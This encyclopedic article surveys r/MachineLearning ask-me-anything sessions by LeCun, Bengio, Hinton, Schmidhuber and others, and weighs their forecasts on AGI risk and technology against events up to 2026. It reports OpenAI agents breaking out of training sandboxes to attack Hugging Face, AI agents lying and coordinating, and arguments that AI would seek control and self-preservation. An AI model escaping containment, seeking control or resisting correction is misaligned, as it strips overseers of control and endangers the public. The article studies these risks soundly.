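# Ask-me-anything sessions by AI researchers and laboratories on Reddit's r/MachineLearning, 2014–2019

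## What the sessions were and who took part

r/MachineLearning is a discussion forum on the website Reddit for people who work on machine learning, study it or follow it out of interest. Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn from data instead of following rules that a programmer has written out. Between 2014 and 2019 some of the field's best-known researchers came to the forum for "Ask me anything" sessions, or AMAs, in which a guest answers written questions from users. Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, who later shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep neural networks, each held one in 2014. Teams from OpenAI, Google Brain and DeepMind followed.

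Users asked about algorithms, software and careers. They also asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most intellectual work that people can do, and about whether AI might become an existential risk, a danger that could kill all of humanity or permanently ruin its future. The guests answered years before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 brought such questions to the general public, and many of their answers can now be checked.

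### How an AMA works

The format came from another Reddit forum, r/IAmA, which opened in May 2009 and asks guests to prove their identity. The forum r/science began its own series with scientists in January 2014 and ended it in 2018. According to LSE's *Why science communicators should mourn the loss of Reddit's Ask Me Anything* (2018), those sessions soon ran almost daily, and some received tens of thousands of upvotes. r/MachineLearning held a few sessions a year at most, for a more specialised audience.

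Any user can vote a question or an answer up or down, and the popular ones rise towards the top of the page. A session with enough upvotes can reach Reddit's front page, where millions of people may see it. Users often post questions before the guest arrives. On 10 August 2016, Search Engine Roundtable's *The Google Brain Team To Answer Questions On Machine Learning Tomorrow* (2016) told readers that they could already submit questions for the next day, and warned that the staff on Google's list "may or may not respond". Guests choose which questions to answer and type their replies underneath. They can also openly decline to answer. ACS's *Why AI needs diversity* reported that when a user asked how much Google spent on the Brain team, its leader Jeff Dean replied that the company did not disclose its budget.

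*Quick facts on the Google Brain AMA* (2016), a blogger's tally, counted around 40 questions about the education needed for a career in the field. That was about 5% of the total, which implies some 800 questions in all. These were the most repetitive questions, and they were among the least visible because each had about one upvote. The answer with the most votes was an anecdote about the invention of dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network. In the session of Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist working in Switzerland, the most popular question was a complaint from a user who asked why his group did not publish the code behind its competition wins. That question opens *Juergen Schmidhuber's answers from the Reddit AMA*, a selection by the machine learning blog FastML.

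Guests spent different amounts of time on their sessions. Michael I. Jordan, a statistician and machine learning researcher at Berkeley, spent a morning on his. Schmidhuber started on 4 March 2015 and was still answering questions on 6 March and afterwards.

### The field in 2014

Most of the guests worked on neural networks, which are programs built from many simple connected units. Training adjusts the strength of the connections, called weights, until the outputs are right. Deep learning means training networks with many layers, so that they learn their own features from data. The standard method, backpropagation, works out how much each weight contributed to an error and adjusts that weight slightly to reduce the error.

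A network can learn in several ways. Supervised learning uses examples that people have labelled, such as photographs marked "cat" or "dog". Unsupervised learning finds structure in unlabelled data. When the system does this by predicting hidden or later parts of its own data, such as the next word, researchers now call it self-supervised learning. Reinforcement learning uses trial and error, guided by a reward signal. DeepMind's game-playing programs combined it with self-play, in which the system trains on games against itself or its earlier versions.

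Two neural network designs come up often in the sessions. A convolutional network, LeCun's speciality, detects the same small patterns anywhere in an image. A recurrent neural network (RNN) processes a sequence step by step and retains information from earlier steps, which suits speech and text. The best-known kind of RNN is the LSTM (long short-term memory), which Schmidhuber's groups developed in the 1990s and 2000s.

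Neural networks had only recently come back into favour. LeCun recalled in his session that papers on convolutional networks had struggled to get into the main machine learning conference until about 2007, and into the leading computer vision conferences until 2013. In answers excerpted in FastML's *Yann LeCun's answers from the Reddit AMA*, he attributed the revival to ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled photographs, and to graphics processors fast enough to train huge networks on it. By May 2014 deep learning was the dominant method for recognising the sounds of speech and was quickly becoming so for several tasks in vision. LeCun thought language would be next.

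The successes so far had come from supervised learning. LeCun acknowledged this, although he and his colleagues expected future progress to come from other approaches. Jordan, who came from outside the deep learning camp, largely agreed. A reader's notes on his session, velvel (2014), in *Michael Jordan 2014 Reddit*, attribute the success to supervised backpropagation and a great deal of data, and describe unsupervised learning as the holy grail. Less than a year after LeCun's session, the advance into language was under way. In March 2015, Schmidhuber listed 17 recent benchmark records for LSTMs, including one for a Google system that translated English into French. He credited seven of the records to Google, Microsoft or IBM.

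Those companies were also hiring researchers. Google had started its Brain project in 2011 to see what large datasets and large amounts of computation could do for perception and language (Dean and Vinyals, 2015, *Large Scale Distributed Systems for Training Neural Networks*). In March 2013 it bought DNNresearch, a small company that had grown out of Hinton's university group, and by the time of LeCun's session it had also bought DeepMind in London. Facebook had put LeCun in charge of its new AI laboratory. The day after his AMA, the blog Nuit Blanche reported in *Reddit, Meetups* (2014) that Andrew Ng, known for his popular online course in machine learning, had become chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. Bengio stayed at his university. He told the forum that academia let him choose his own problems and talk freely about his work, but added that colleagues in the big industrial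 laboratories had some of that freedom too.

### The guests and their posts

| Date | Guest | Post at the time | Since then |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2014 | Yoshua Bengio | Professor at the University of Montreal, head of its machine learning laboratory | Founded LawZero, an AI safety non-profit, in 2025 |
| 15 May 2014 | Yann LeCun | Director of Facebook AI Research; professor at New York University | Left Meta, Facebook's parent company, around the end of 2025 to found a start-up, AMI Labs |
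| September 2014 | Michael I. Jordan | Professor at the University of California, Berkeley | Emeritus at Berkeley; researcher at Inria in Paris |
| November 2014 | Geoffrey Hinton | Professor at the University of Toronto; part-time researcher at Google | Left Google in 2023; shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024 |
| From 4 March 2015 | Jürgen Schmidhuber | Head of a research group at IDSIA, a Swiss AI institute | Moved to KAUST in Saudi Arabia in 2021 to lead its AI initiative |
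| 2015 | Andrew Ng and Adam Coates | Baidu's laboratory in Silicon Valley | Ng left Baidu in 2017 and founded DeepLearning.AI, a teaching company |
| January 2016 | OpenAI: Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever, Andrej Karpathy, Durk Kingma, John Schulman, Vicki Cheung, Wojciech Zaremba | Brockman was chief technology officer, Sutskever research director; the others were researchers and engineers | Brockman became OpenAI's president. Sutskever left in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence. Karpathy, Kingma and Schulman left too |
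| 11 August 2016 | Google Brain, with Jeff Dean answering most | Dean led the team | Google merged Brain with DeepMind in 2023 and made Dean its chief scientist |
| 2017, before 8 November | Google Brain, second session | As above | As above |
| October 2017 | DeepMind's AlphaGo team | David Silver led the research on AlphaGo | Silver left in early 2026 to found Ineffable Intelligence |
| January 2019 | DeepMind's AlphaStar team, with professional players of the video game StarCraft II | Oriol Vinyals and Silver led the project together | Vinyals became a technical leader of Google's Gemini models |

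The session with Ng and Coates is less well known than the others. Analytics Vidhya's *Get Knowledge from Best Ever Data Science Discussions on Reddit* (2016) lists it beside those of Hinton, LeCun, Bengio and Schmidhuber. The evidence that Google Brain returned in 2017 is a post on Google's blog, *Meet a few of our machine learning makers*, in which Welch (2017) pointed readers on 8 November to a "recent" AMA as well as the one from 2016.

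From 2016 on, all the guests in the table are teams. Some had something to announce, and the teams had more at stake than a professor answering alone, as Jordan did. OpenAI was a few weeks old, and users wanted to know how it had started and what it planned to work on. The AlphaGo team took questions in the same month that *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) presented a version of their program that had learned the board game without studying human games. The AlphaStar session accompanied DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), which announced on 24 January that a program had beaten a top StarCraft II professional 5–0.

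The forum has since grown to about 3.1 million members, according to The Hive Index's *About r/MachineLearning*, and its description now directs people who want to discuss AGI to r/singularity. OpenAI has also changed forums, and its chief executive Sam Altman and several colleagues held a January 2025 AMA about the model o3-mini on r/OpenAI.

### What kind of evidence the answers are

An AMA has a clear advantage over a press interview because guests write their own words and no editor adds a headline. A few weeks after Jordan's session, the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum published an interview with him titled *Machine-Learning Maestro Michael Jordan on the Delusions of Big Data* (Gomes, 2014). Jordan protested in a statement, reposted in *Michael I. Jordan* (Lev-Ari, 2014), that he did not regard big data as a delusion and that the magazine had chosen the title without his knowledge.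 He thought the core of the interview was sound because there he spoke in his own words. He remembered the AMA as "a fun and engaging way to spend a morning".

In November a forum user asked Hinton about Jordan's interview. Hinton replied that he shared the worry about hype but disagreed on other points, including how much deep learning owed to the study of the brain. KDnuggets' *Geoff Hinton AMA* reported the exchange. It is a fair example of how users asked about whatever they had been reading and guests responded on the spot.

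That speed is also a weakness. Guests wrote their answers in minutes, in a chatty tone and with jokes (LeCun said he "totally" hated sampling, a family of statistical methods), and nobody reviewed them. In three lines of text, a considered position can look the same as a passing mood. Company employees also had to consider their employers, as Dean's reply about the budget shows. Because users chose the questions, a guest may have said nothing about some danger only because nobody asked, or because the question got too few votes to be noticed.

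Much of the record also circulates in excerpts that people selected for particular purposes. FastML picked answers its editors found interesting, and Yuret (2014), in *Reddit AMA with Yann Lecun*, chose advice for students from the same session. Futurism's *The best answers from the OpenAI AMA* includes a notice that questions and answers "may be edited for length and clarity". The Alignment Newsletter, an AI safety research digest, quoted two answers from the AlphaStar session, both about technical details of the training.

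Some excerpts changed the text as well as shortening it. Analytics Vidhya used three quotations from each guest, and its career advice from LeCun joins sentences that other selections keep separate. One of them, about learning what to ignore and how to approximate, was originally LeCun's explanation of why physics is useful. Analytics Vidhya also left the words "in the near future" out of Schmidhuber's forecast that recurrent networks would grow much larger, and readers need those words to judge the forecast. FastML has the fuller wording in both cases, so it is the safer source where the two differ.

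Two press reports on Google Brain's 2016 session show how much selective coverage can distort the picture of what was discussed. ACS led with diversity in the field and included Dean's remark that an "AI apocalypse" did not worry him, though AI safety and policy did. Tom's Hardware's *Google Brain AMA* covered quantum computing, techniques for protecting privacy and the team's relations with DeepMind, but did not mention the dangers of AI. Both reports describe work on a diabetic eye disease, but they otherwise overlap little.

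## What individual researchers said about AGI and its dangers

LeCun and Schmidhuber both answered direct questions about dangerous AI on the forum. LeCun thought people would have time to prepare for any danger, but Schmidhuber thought nobody could keep control of machines much smarter than people, and he was cheerful about it. Bengio and Hinton became known for their warnings about AI only in 2023, and Jordan still rejects those warnings.

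### LeCun: far off, gradual, and time to prepare

In May 2014 one user asked LeCun for his biggest hopes and fears about AI, and another asked about "Friendly AI", the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's programme to work out how to give a superintelligent machine safe goals before anyone could build one. LeCun replied that people were "still very, very far" from machines intelligent enough to be an existential risk, and so had time to think about it. He added that it was "a problem we have to take very seriously", as people had done with biotechnology and nuclear technology.

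In his two answers, LeCun argued that dangerous machines were a long way off, that AI would arrive progressively rather than "one day out of the blue", and that societies would use the interval to write guidelines and safety measures, as they did for earlier technologies. He expected AI to be neither more nor less disruptive than indoor plumbing, vaccines, the car or the internet. The comparison is less dismissive than it sounds, because plumbing and vaccines helped people live longer.

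He gave no date, so "very, very far" is hard to judge. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* cites a 2014 survey by Müller and Bostrom in which AI researchers, on average, put a 50% chance on human-level AI by 2040 and 90% by 2075. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, expected human-level AI in the mid-2020s and predicted that many people would not accept that it had happened.

Most of the forecasts from November 2026 are closer to Legg's. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expected AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. The update gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expected AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030.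 In a debate that Patel published on 27 November, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a later median date of 2040 for full automation, and about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029.

The shortest of these forecasts implies a wait of about 13 years from LeCun's session, and Erdil's median implies 26. A wait of 26 years might generously be called "very, very far", but 13 hardly could. The premise could only hold for a limited time anyway, so someone who relied on it in 2014 cannot simply repeat it at the end of 2026, when even Erdil sees a one in five chance of drastic change within about two years.

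LeCun still defends the premise that AI will arrive gradually. At an event in Seoul on 12 October, he argued that AI evolves step by step in many separate fields, so no superhuman system can suddenly appear and rule over people (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). The record since 2014 partly supports him, since speech recognition, vision and language improved one after another in public view. But he also said that today's AI only reproduces knowledge people already have, "except" in mathematics and software development. These exceptions weaken his argument, because AI research consists largely of mathematics and programming. If AI speeds up that research, progress everywhere else could speed up too, even though it has been gradual so far. The AI Futures Project bases its forecast of a short timeline mainly on an estimate that AI has already begun to speed up research at one laboratory.

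The third premise requires people to use the time they have, and the evidence that they do is poor. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents had broken out of a "sandbox", a closed environment meant to isolate them. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, reported that OpenAI disclosed more hacks in September, some of which took place after it had added safeguards. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he had "zero concerns" about such incidents. He blamed "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes and called the incidents "totally preventable". He may be right about the sandboxes, but a leading company still failed to prevent the incidents, even after adding safeguards, so it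 has not made good use of the twelve years that LeCun was counting on.

His view of regulation makes this harder to fix. In April 2023 he said he was "all for regulating products" but saw no point in regulating research and development, according to *Views of prominent AI developers on risk from AI*, a collection of dated quotations by AI Impacts. The agents escaped from environments that OpenAI used for training, so a rule that covered only finished products would not have applied to them.

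LeCun later added an argument that does not depend on timing. In 2018 he told the author Martin Ford that the wish to rule the world does not come with intelligence but is "correlated with testosterone". If that is right, even very intelligent machines would be safe unless somebody built such a desire into them. He also became more dismissive of the danger. In 2014 he had advised taking the problem very seriously. In 2019 he conceded that there would be mistakes, just as early jetliners lost wings, but disagreed that there was a high risk of building an existential threat by accident. By March 2023 he was calling the problem of aligning AI with human aims "ridiculously overblown". In October 2026 he told Forlini that he was not worried "at all" about extinction, and that warnings from the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic did great harm to a frightened public.

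### Schmidhuber: no lasting control, but few conflicts

Ten months after LeCun's session, a user asked Schmidhuber about the threat that superintelligence posed to mankind. In his answer, which FastML reproduces, Schmidhuber first guessed that there was "no lasting way of controlling" systems that are much smarter than humans, curious and creative, and that pursue their own goals. LeCun has never conceded this. Schmidhuber then gave two reasons for hope.

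One of his arguments was that very intelligent AIs will mostly care about other very intelligent AIs, because people and animals take an interest in those they can compete or work with, as politicians do in other politicians and goats in other goats. He said that people are far smarter than ants yet do not wipe them out, "except for the few that invade our homes", and that all the world's ants still weigh about as much as all its people.

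Schmidhuber's other argument was about resources. Humans, he argued, need the thin biosphere of one planet, which is full of oxygen that makes many robots rust. Robots could instead build self-replicating factories out of the asteroid belt and run them on sunlight that never reaches the Earth, which gets less than a billionth of the Sun's output. He asked why advanced robots should care much about "our puny territory". His figure for sunlight is correct. The Earth's disc blocks a fraction (R/2d)² of the Sun's light, or roughly half a billionth, where R is the planet's radius (about 6,400 km) and d is its distance from the Sun (about 150 million km).

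In another answer he guessed that the biggest threat to humans would always be other humans, because they share similar goals and similar goals lead to conflict. Both of his reasons rest on this principle, and it is the weakest part of his argument. Agents with entirely different goals may still need the same energy, metal and land. A builder who has no feelings about ants will pour concrete over a nest that is in the way. Ants survive as a group because so many of them live in places people do not want, but that does not protect the ones on the building site. In September 2026 Hinton gave an example involving people. He imagined an AI that is given the task of reducing carbon dioxide in the atmosphere and works out that the easiest way is to get rid of people. He told the *Atlantic*, in remarks that Ma reported, that a really smart system would understand that nobody had meant this. But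 he thought that even a benevolent one would often take control away from people, because that is how to get things done.

Space does not remove the difficulty, at least not early on, because the first robot factories would need a site and the mines, power stations and launch sites are all on Earth. A system that maximizes its resources would also have a use for the half-billionth of the Sun's light that reaches Earth, unless its goals make it stop.

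Schmidhuber's defenders can reply that sparing the Earth would take so few resources that even a slight regard for life would be enough. In a podcast interview that getAbstract's *Jürgen Schmidhuber* (2025) dates to 16 January 2025, Schmidhuber himself argued that superintelligent AI scientists would want to protect life because they would be fascinated by their own origins. This argument is better than the one about ants, but it makes humanity's safety depend on the machines' curiosity rather than their indifference. Curiosity might not protect humanity, since human biologists conserve some animals and dissect others.

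Another of Schmidhuber's answers on the forum also counts against him. He called the concerns of Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who warns about AI, "reasonable", and described what might be done with a Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes its own code only when it can prove that the change is an improvement by the standard its designer first gave it. The designer could start it on the right path, but other people would build Gödel machines with other standards, the machines would compete, and some would "find a niche to survive". Slate Star Codex, which quotes the answer, also quotes Marcus Hutter, a theorist who once worked at the same Swiss institute and who expected evolutionary pressure in such a society to breed agents that "compete about computational resources". Under that kind of selection, the agents that last are those good at getting resources, whether or not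 they are interested in where they came from.

Schmidhuber's views have hardly changed since. He repeated the ant comparison to the consulting firm BCG in 2017, with frogs in place of goats. In a talk quoted by organism.earth, he predicted that AIs would spread through the solar system and the galaxy, and that humans would not be able to follow in the long run. He does not expect a few companies to hold the power in the meantime. In *Interview with Jürgen Schmidhuber*, he estimated that a $500 billion data centre would be worth $5 billion in ten years, and concluded that everyone would own cheap and powerful AI. That may make monopolies less likely, but it would also mean that many more people set the machines' goals.

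### How Bengio and Hinton came to warn of extinction

Published accounts of the other three sessions offer little on this subject. Two reports on Hinton's AMA, one from KDnuggets, include neither a date for AGI nor a view on extinction. Both cover only parts of a long session, so he may have addressed these topics elsewhere in it.

The best evidence of Bengio's early views is an interview from January 2016, two years after his AMA. *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks* (V_V, 2016) quotes him as saying that people ought to be talking about the risks, but that misuse worried him more than computers taking over the world. He had in mind military uses, manipulative advertising and lost jobs. He did not expect an AI to improve itself rapidly, because machine learning was "a painstaking, slow process" that needed millions of examples and produced very specialised systems. In 2018 he told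 Ford that scenarios of runaway superintelligence were not compatible with "how we build AI right now". David Krueger, then a doctoral student in Bengio's laboratory, had already written in a comment under V_V's post that Bengio, LeCun and Ng had all shifted towards taking the issue more seriously.

Bengio had been calm about AI's dangers because of the methods then in use, but those methods later changed. In March 2023, four months after the release of ChatGPT, he signed an open letter calling for a pause in training very large AI systems. He gave one of his reasons to the *Financial Times* in May, saying that experts' disagreement about whether AI could be dangerous meant that nobody knew, and "if we don't know, it means we must act to protect ourselves". LeCun opposed the letter, calling it "a new wave of obscurantism".

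Hinton left Google that spring so that he could speak freely. He told the *New York Times* that he had once thought machines smarter than people were at least 30 to 50 years away, but no longer did. So he too had relied on something like LeCun's first premise. At a conference in May, in remarks collected by AI Impacts, he said he worried that sooner or later someone would let an AI create its own subgoals, the intermediate steps towards a goal. The AI would soon find that getting more control is a very good subgoal, because it helps with almost everything else. He added that a system much smarter than people could achieve its goals by persuading people to act for it. At the end of that month both men signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, which placed the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war.

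The argument about subgoals is a direct answer to LeCun's remark about testosterone. Control is useful both for fetching coffee and for curing cancer, so a machine that plans well enough will seek it for either goal, even if it has no taste for power.

In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, a post of 11 September 2026, Bengio offered a set of hypotheses about the cause. Developers first train a model to imitate human writing, most of it by people who were pursuing goals and wanted to stay alive. They then train it further with reinforcement learning. The resulting model behaves as if it were still pursuing rewards, and staying in operation and gaining control would help it obtain almost any of them. Bengio warned that "seek" and "try" are shorthand and don't imply consciousness. The hypotheses are partly explanations after the fact, but they also lead to the prediction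 that this kind of misbehaviour should get worse unless developers change how they train models, because larger models with longer training are better at finding ways to reach their goals.

Hinton is best known for his estimates of the risk. He spoke of a 10% chance of catastrophe in 2023, and in an interview with the *Guardian* in October 2026 he put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity in the coming decades at 10% to 20%. A month earlier, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, had complained that the figure rested on neither science nor research. According to 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), Hinton replied that he was not predicting anything and only wanted to convey that something extremely serious could really happen. He added that nobody would get into a car that had a 10% chance of rolling over. Hinton thus concedes most of Huang's point about the number, but this doesn't affect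 the argument about subgoals, which deserves more attention than the percentage.

In September Hinton told reporters that the US Congress might have only a year left to impose safety measures. He wants independent evaluators to test models, much as regulators test drugs, and compares good regulation to a steering wheel rather than brakes. By November he was predicting an AI "Chernobyl" (Kennedy, 2026, *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*).

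Bengio's outlook has been less steady. In January 2026 he told Goldman (2026) that his new research had made him more optimistic about AI safety "by a big margin". His non-profit, LawZero, is developing Scientist AI, a system meant to explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. He told the World Economic Forum in an interview that nobody yet knew how to stop AI systems from trying to preserve themselves, but that he thought there was a solution. By September he was warning that humanity was "losing control" and needed guardrails like those on nuclear arms (The Korea Times, *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio*, 2026). He gave CBS News a similar warning in November (*"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*). These views are compatible, since he could believe that a solution exists but doubt that it will be adopted in time. Critics of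 Scientist AI argue that frontier models are advancing so fast, and are so expensive to match, that it may arrive too late to matter, even with the CAN$300 million LawZero has received from Canada and Germany.

### Jordan's dissent and the dispute over control

Jordan objects to the whole discussion of AGI. In a speech accepting a Spanish science prize, Jordan (2025) called the supposed imminent arrival of superintelligence science fiction, which he described as "a childlike way to think about the future of humanity". He objected partly because the public can contribute to a debate about AI's economic and social questions, which everyone deals with every day, but has nothing to contribute to one about a superintelligence that changes everything. HEC Paris also counted him among the academics who did not accept the predictions that industry leaders made in late 2024, when Anthropic's Dario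 Amodei suggested that AGI might come as early as 2026.

He repeated the charge in October 2026 to Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, this time criticizing Hinton by name. As Jordan tells it, Hinton believes that researchers have worked out how the brain learns and can reproduce it in silicon, make any number of copies and combine what the copies learn, eventually producing superintelligence. Jordan found none of these steps credible. He is surely too dismissive of the copying step, since companies already train many copies of one network on different data and merge what they learn, which no two brains can do. The first step is more doubtful, but Hinton's warning does not depend on it, because a machine could overtake people without working as they do. Jordan was kinder about Bengio, who he said "takes action" on safety.

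Jordan's most useful point was that chemical engineers would never let explosions happen just to see how bad they could get, yet OpenAI had let its agents act without restriction and had encouraged them. LeCun's complaint about leaky sandboxes is similar. Both men think ordinary professional discipline would solve the problem. Bengio would also like more discipline, but he says nobody knows how to train self-preservation out of a goal-seeking system. If he is right, the discipline Jordan asks for does not yet exist, because AI researchers lack the kind of knowledge that chemical engineers have about what makes a mixture explode.

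The five men disagree more about what will happen next than about what happened in July 2026. If LeCun and Jordan are right, escapes should become rare once companies build proper containment, even as the models improve. Bengio and Hinton would expect better models to find new ways out, and Schmidhuber's 2015 answer implies that no containment will work permanently. The hacks that followed OpenAI's extra safeguards are some evidence against LeCun and Jordan's view. But they come from a single company over a few months, and LeCun can fairly say that nobody has yet tried a well-built sandbox.

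## What individual researchers expected of the technology

The technical forecasts from the sessions are easier to assess than the views on danger, because most of their deadlines have passed. The guests were good at predicting what machines would learn to do, but worse at predicting which methods would make it possible. Schmidhuber backed recurrent networks and Hinton backed a design called capsules, but the transformer, which a Google team introduced in 2017, overtook both. LeCun came closest to predicting the method that prevailed, though he now doubts that it is enough.

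### LeCun and Bengio on learning without labels

In May 2014 LeCun told the forum that "everyone agrees that the future is in unsupervised learning", in an answer that FastML reproduces. He thought it essential for language and video, but said few researchers believed they had a good way to do it. Bengio also called unsupervised learning crucial and said that researchers did not yet "do it right", in *What Is Deep Learning And Where Is It Headed?*, a set of answers written for Quora.

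LeCun set no deadline beyond "the next several years". A fair test is whether networks trained first on unlabelled data beat networks trained only on labelled examples, and in language they did so in 2018. OpenAI's first GPT model, released that June, was first trained to predict the next word in about 7,000 unpublished books. At each point the network assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary, and training adjusts the weights to reduce −log p, where p is the probability it assigned to the word that came next. To raise p, the network has to learn grammar, then facts, and eventually some reasoning. After brief further training on labelled examples, the model beat the previous best results on 9 of 12 language tests. Four years earlier, LeCun's list of promising research areas, which Yuret also copied out, had included "prediction-based methods for temporal/sequential signals", which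 describes GPT well.

He also gave advice about size: "Make your network bigger and bigger until the accuracy stops increasing." He then recommended regularising it, using techniques such as dropout to stop it from memorising its examples, before making it bigger still and pre-training it without labels. He explained that a network much larger than the task requires has a great many equally good settings of its weights, so training finds one easily.

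In language, accuracy kept increasing. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI measured how the prediction error, the average of −log p, changed with the number of weights N. Given enough text and computing power, it fell in proportion to N^−0.076, so a network ten times larger had an error about 16% lower. GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, followed within months. The amount of training text also mattered. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights, beat a DeepMind model four times its size trained with the same amount of computing, because it had trained on more than four times as much text.

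One of LeCun's forecasts had a deadline. Asked for the biggest applications of the coming decade, he named natural dialogue systems, self-driving cars and robots, including maintenance robots. ChatGPT fulfilled the first prediction 18 months before the decade ended in May 2024. By then Waymo was carrying passengers without a driver in a few American cities, so the ​second was partly correct. The robots did not arrive. According to *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (Nam, 2026), LeCun himself said at the October event in Seoul that no robot could yet do what a ten-year-old does without training, and that no car could drive itself everywhere.

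LeCun concludes that language "turns out to be easy" and the physical world does not. He thinks predicting the next word works well for predictable sequences such as code and mathematics, but most events in the world are much less predictable. A system that acts also has to foresee what its actions will do. Jo (2026), in *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI’s shift to physical world*, reported from the same event that LeCun expects the next breakthrough to come from "world models". These predict how an action will change a situation and can therefore plan a series of actions.

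His company AMI Labs is building these with a joint-embedding predictive architecture. The network turns its current input and what comes next into compact numerical summaries, and learns to predict the second summary from the first. It doesn't have to predict every pixel, such as those showing how each leaf on a tree will move. Training has to prevent the network from giving everything the same summary, since its predictions would then always be correct. The idea fits a preference he expressed in 2014, when he listed four uses of unsupervised learning and said he was interested only in learning features. Another of the four was synthesis, the generation of new data, which is what made ChatGPT famous.

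LeCun has bet heavily on this view. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reported that he had raised about $1 billion and had argued in Paris that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online. This argument is weaker than it looks, because children born blind miss most of that visual data and still grow up to understand the world. He also says that systems acting in the digital world need to predict consequences, yet agents built on language models already complete long programming jobs, partly by trying things and correcting the errors. The gap in robotics is real, though. His bet will look good if a robot controlled by a world model can work in an unfamiliar kitchen before one controlled by a descendant of today's language models can.

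### Schmidhuber: a trillion connections, but not in an RNN

Schmidhuber had described something similar on the forum in March 2015. In his version, a controller chooses actions, a "predictive world model" learns from the history of actions and observations, and the controller earns a reward whenever the world model improves. He expected both parts to be recurrent networks, which he considered "the ultimate NNs" because they are general computers that can run loops.

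His most precise forecasts were about scale. He wrote that large LSTMs had about a billion connections and that "soon that will be a trillion, at the same price". He also expected computers in 2035 to be more than 10,000 times faster for the same price, if Moore's law held. Both answers appear on FastML. The 2035 figure requires about 13.3 doublings in 20 years, or one every 18 months. At that pace, the thousandfold rise to a trillion connections would take about ten doublings, or 15 years, which puts his "soon" at about 2030.

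He was early about size but wrong about price, at least for training. Google's Switch Transformer reached 1.6 trillion weights in January 2021, although it used only a small share of them for any one word. The Google translation system on his list of LSTM records had 384 million weights and trained for about ten days on eight graphics processors, or 1,920 processor-hours. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported 2.79 million processor-hours for its V3 model of December 2024, which has 671 billion weights. If an hour on a then-current processor cost about the same in both cases, a network some 1,750 times larger cost about 1,450 times as much to train, because developers had used their faster chips to train on far more text. The price of running a trained network came closer to his forecast. A billion weights fitted easily on one $999 graphics card in 2015. A trillion weights, stored at four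 bits each, need 500 gigabytes, or sixteen of Nvidia's $1,999 cards from 2025, which is 32 times the price for 1,000 times the connections.

The same two cards allow a rough check on Schmidhuber's forecast for 2035. Halfway through the 20 years, speed per dollar should have risen by √10,000, or 100 times. By Nvidia's specifications, the 2015 card, the Titan X, did about 6.6 trillion operations a second on ordinary 32-bit numbers, and the RTX 5090 of January 2025 does about 105 trillion. That is only eight times as much per dollar, or one doubling every 40 months. With four-bit numbers, however, the RTX 5090 reaches about 1,680 trillion, nearly 130 times as much per dollar as the Titan X with 32-bit numbers. Trained networks work well with such low precision, so speed per dollar for running them is slightly ahead of the forecast, though for most other computing it is far behind.

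He was wrong about the kind of network. An RNN updates its memory at every word, h_t = f(h_{t−1}, x_t), where x_t is the new word and h the memory. It cannot start on the thousandth word until it has finished the 999th, so thousands of parallel processors are of little use. It also has to compress all the preceding text into a memory of fixed size.

Bengio's laboratory found a remedy for the memory problem in September 2014, before Schmidhuber's session, when Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio added a mechanism called attention to an RNN translator. Attention let the translator look back at any word of the original sentence. Vaswani and colleagues at Google removed the RNN and kept the attention in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Their network, the transformer, computes a query, a key and a value for each word, all lists of numbers. It compares a word's query with the keys of the other words, turns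 the scores into shares that add up to one, and mixes the values in those proportions. During training it can do this for all the words at once.

The transformer outperformed the LSTM system at translating English into French, a task on Schmidhuber's list. The LSTM system had scored 34.8 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. The transformer scored 41.8 after three and a half days of training on eight newer processors. RNNs had been growing until then. In 2017 another Google team built a network of 137 billion weights around LSTM layers, although most of the weights were in ordinary layers between them. After that, the largest language models were transformers.

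Schmidhuber's argument about loops has held up better than his choice of network. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, but it generates text in a loop, with each word it produces becoming part of the input for the next. Recurrence has also made a modest return, because attention requires four times as many comparisons when the length of a text doubles. Sepp Hochreiter, the student with whom Schmidhuber developed the LSTM, presented an extended version with colleagues in 2024, and several companies now combine recurrent layers with attention in one model.

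### Hinton: video, pooling and capsules

In November 2014 Hinton said he would be disappointed if in five years there was nothing that could "watch a YouTube video and tell a story about what happened". KDnuggets' *Geoffrey Hinton talks about Deep Learning, Google and Everything* quotes the answer. The best test is a video without speech, because a program could summarise dialogue without analysing the images.

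By November 2019 Hinton had reason to be disappointed. Systems could write a sentence about a short clip, and Google's VideoBERT could caption the steps in cooking videos, but none could follow a plot. In February 2024, a little over four years later than Hinton had hoped, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly described events in a 44-minute silent Buster Keaton film. Gemini now accepts a link to a YouTube video and recounts what happens.

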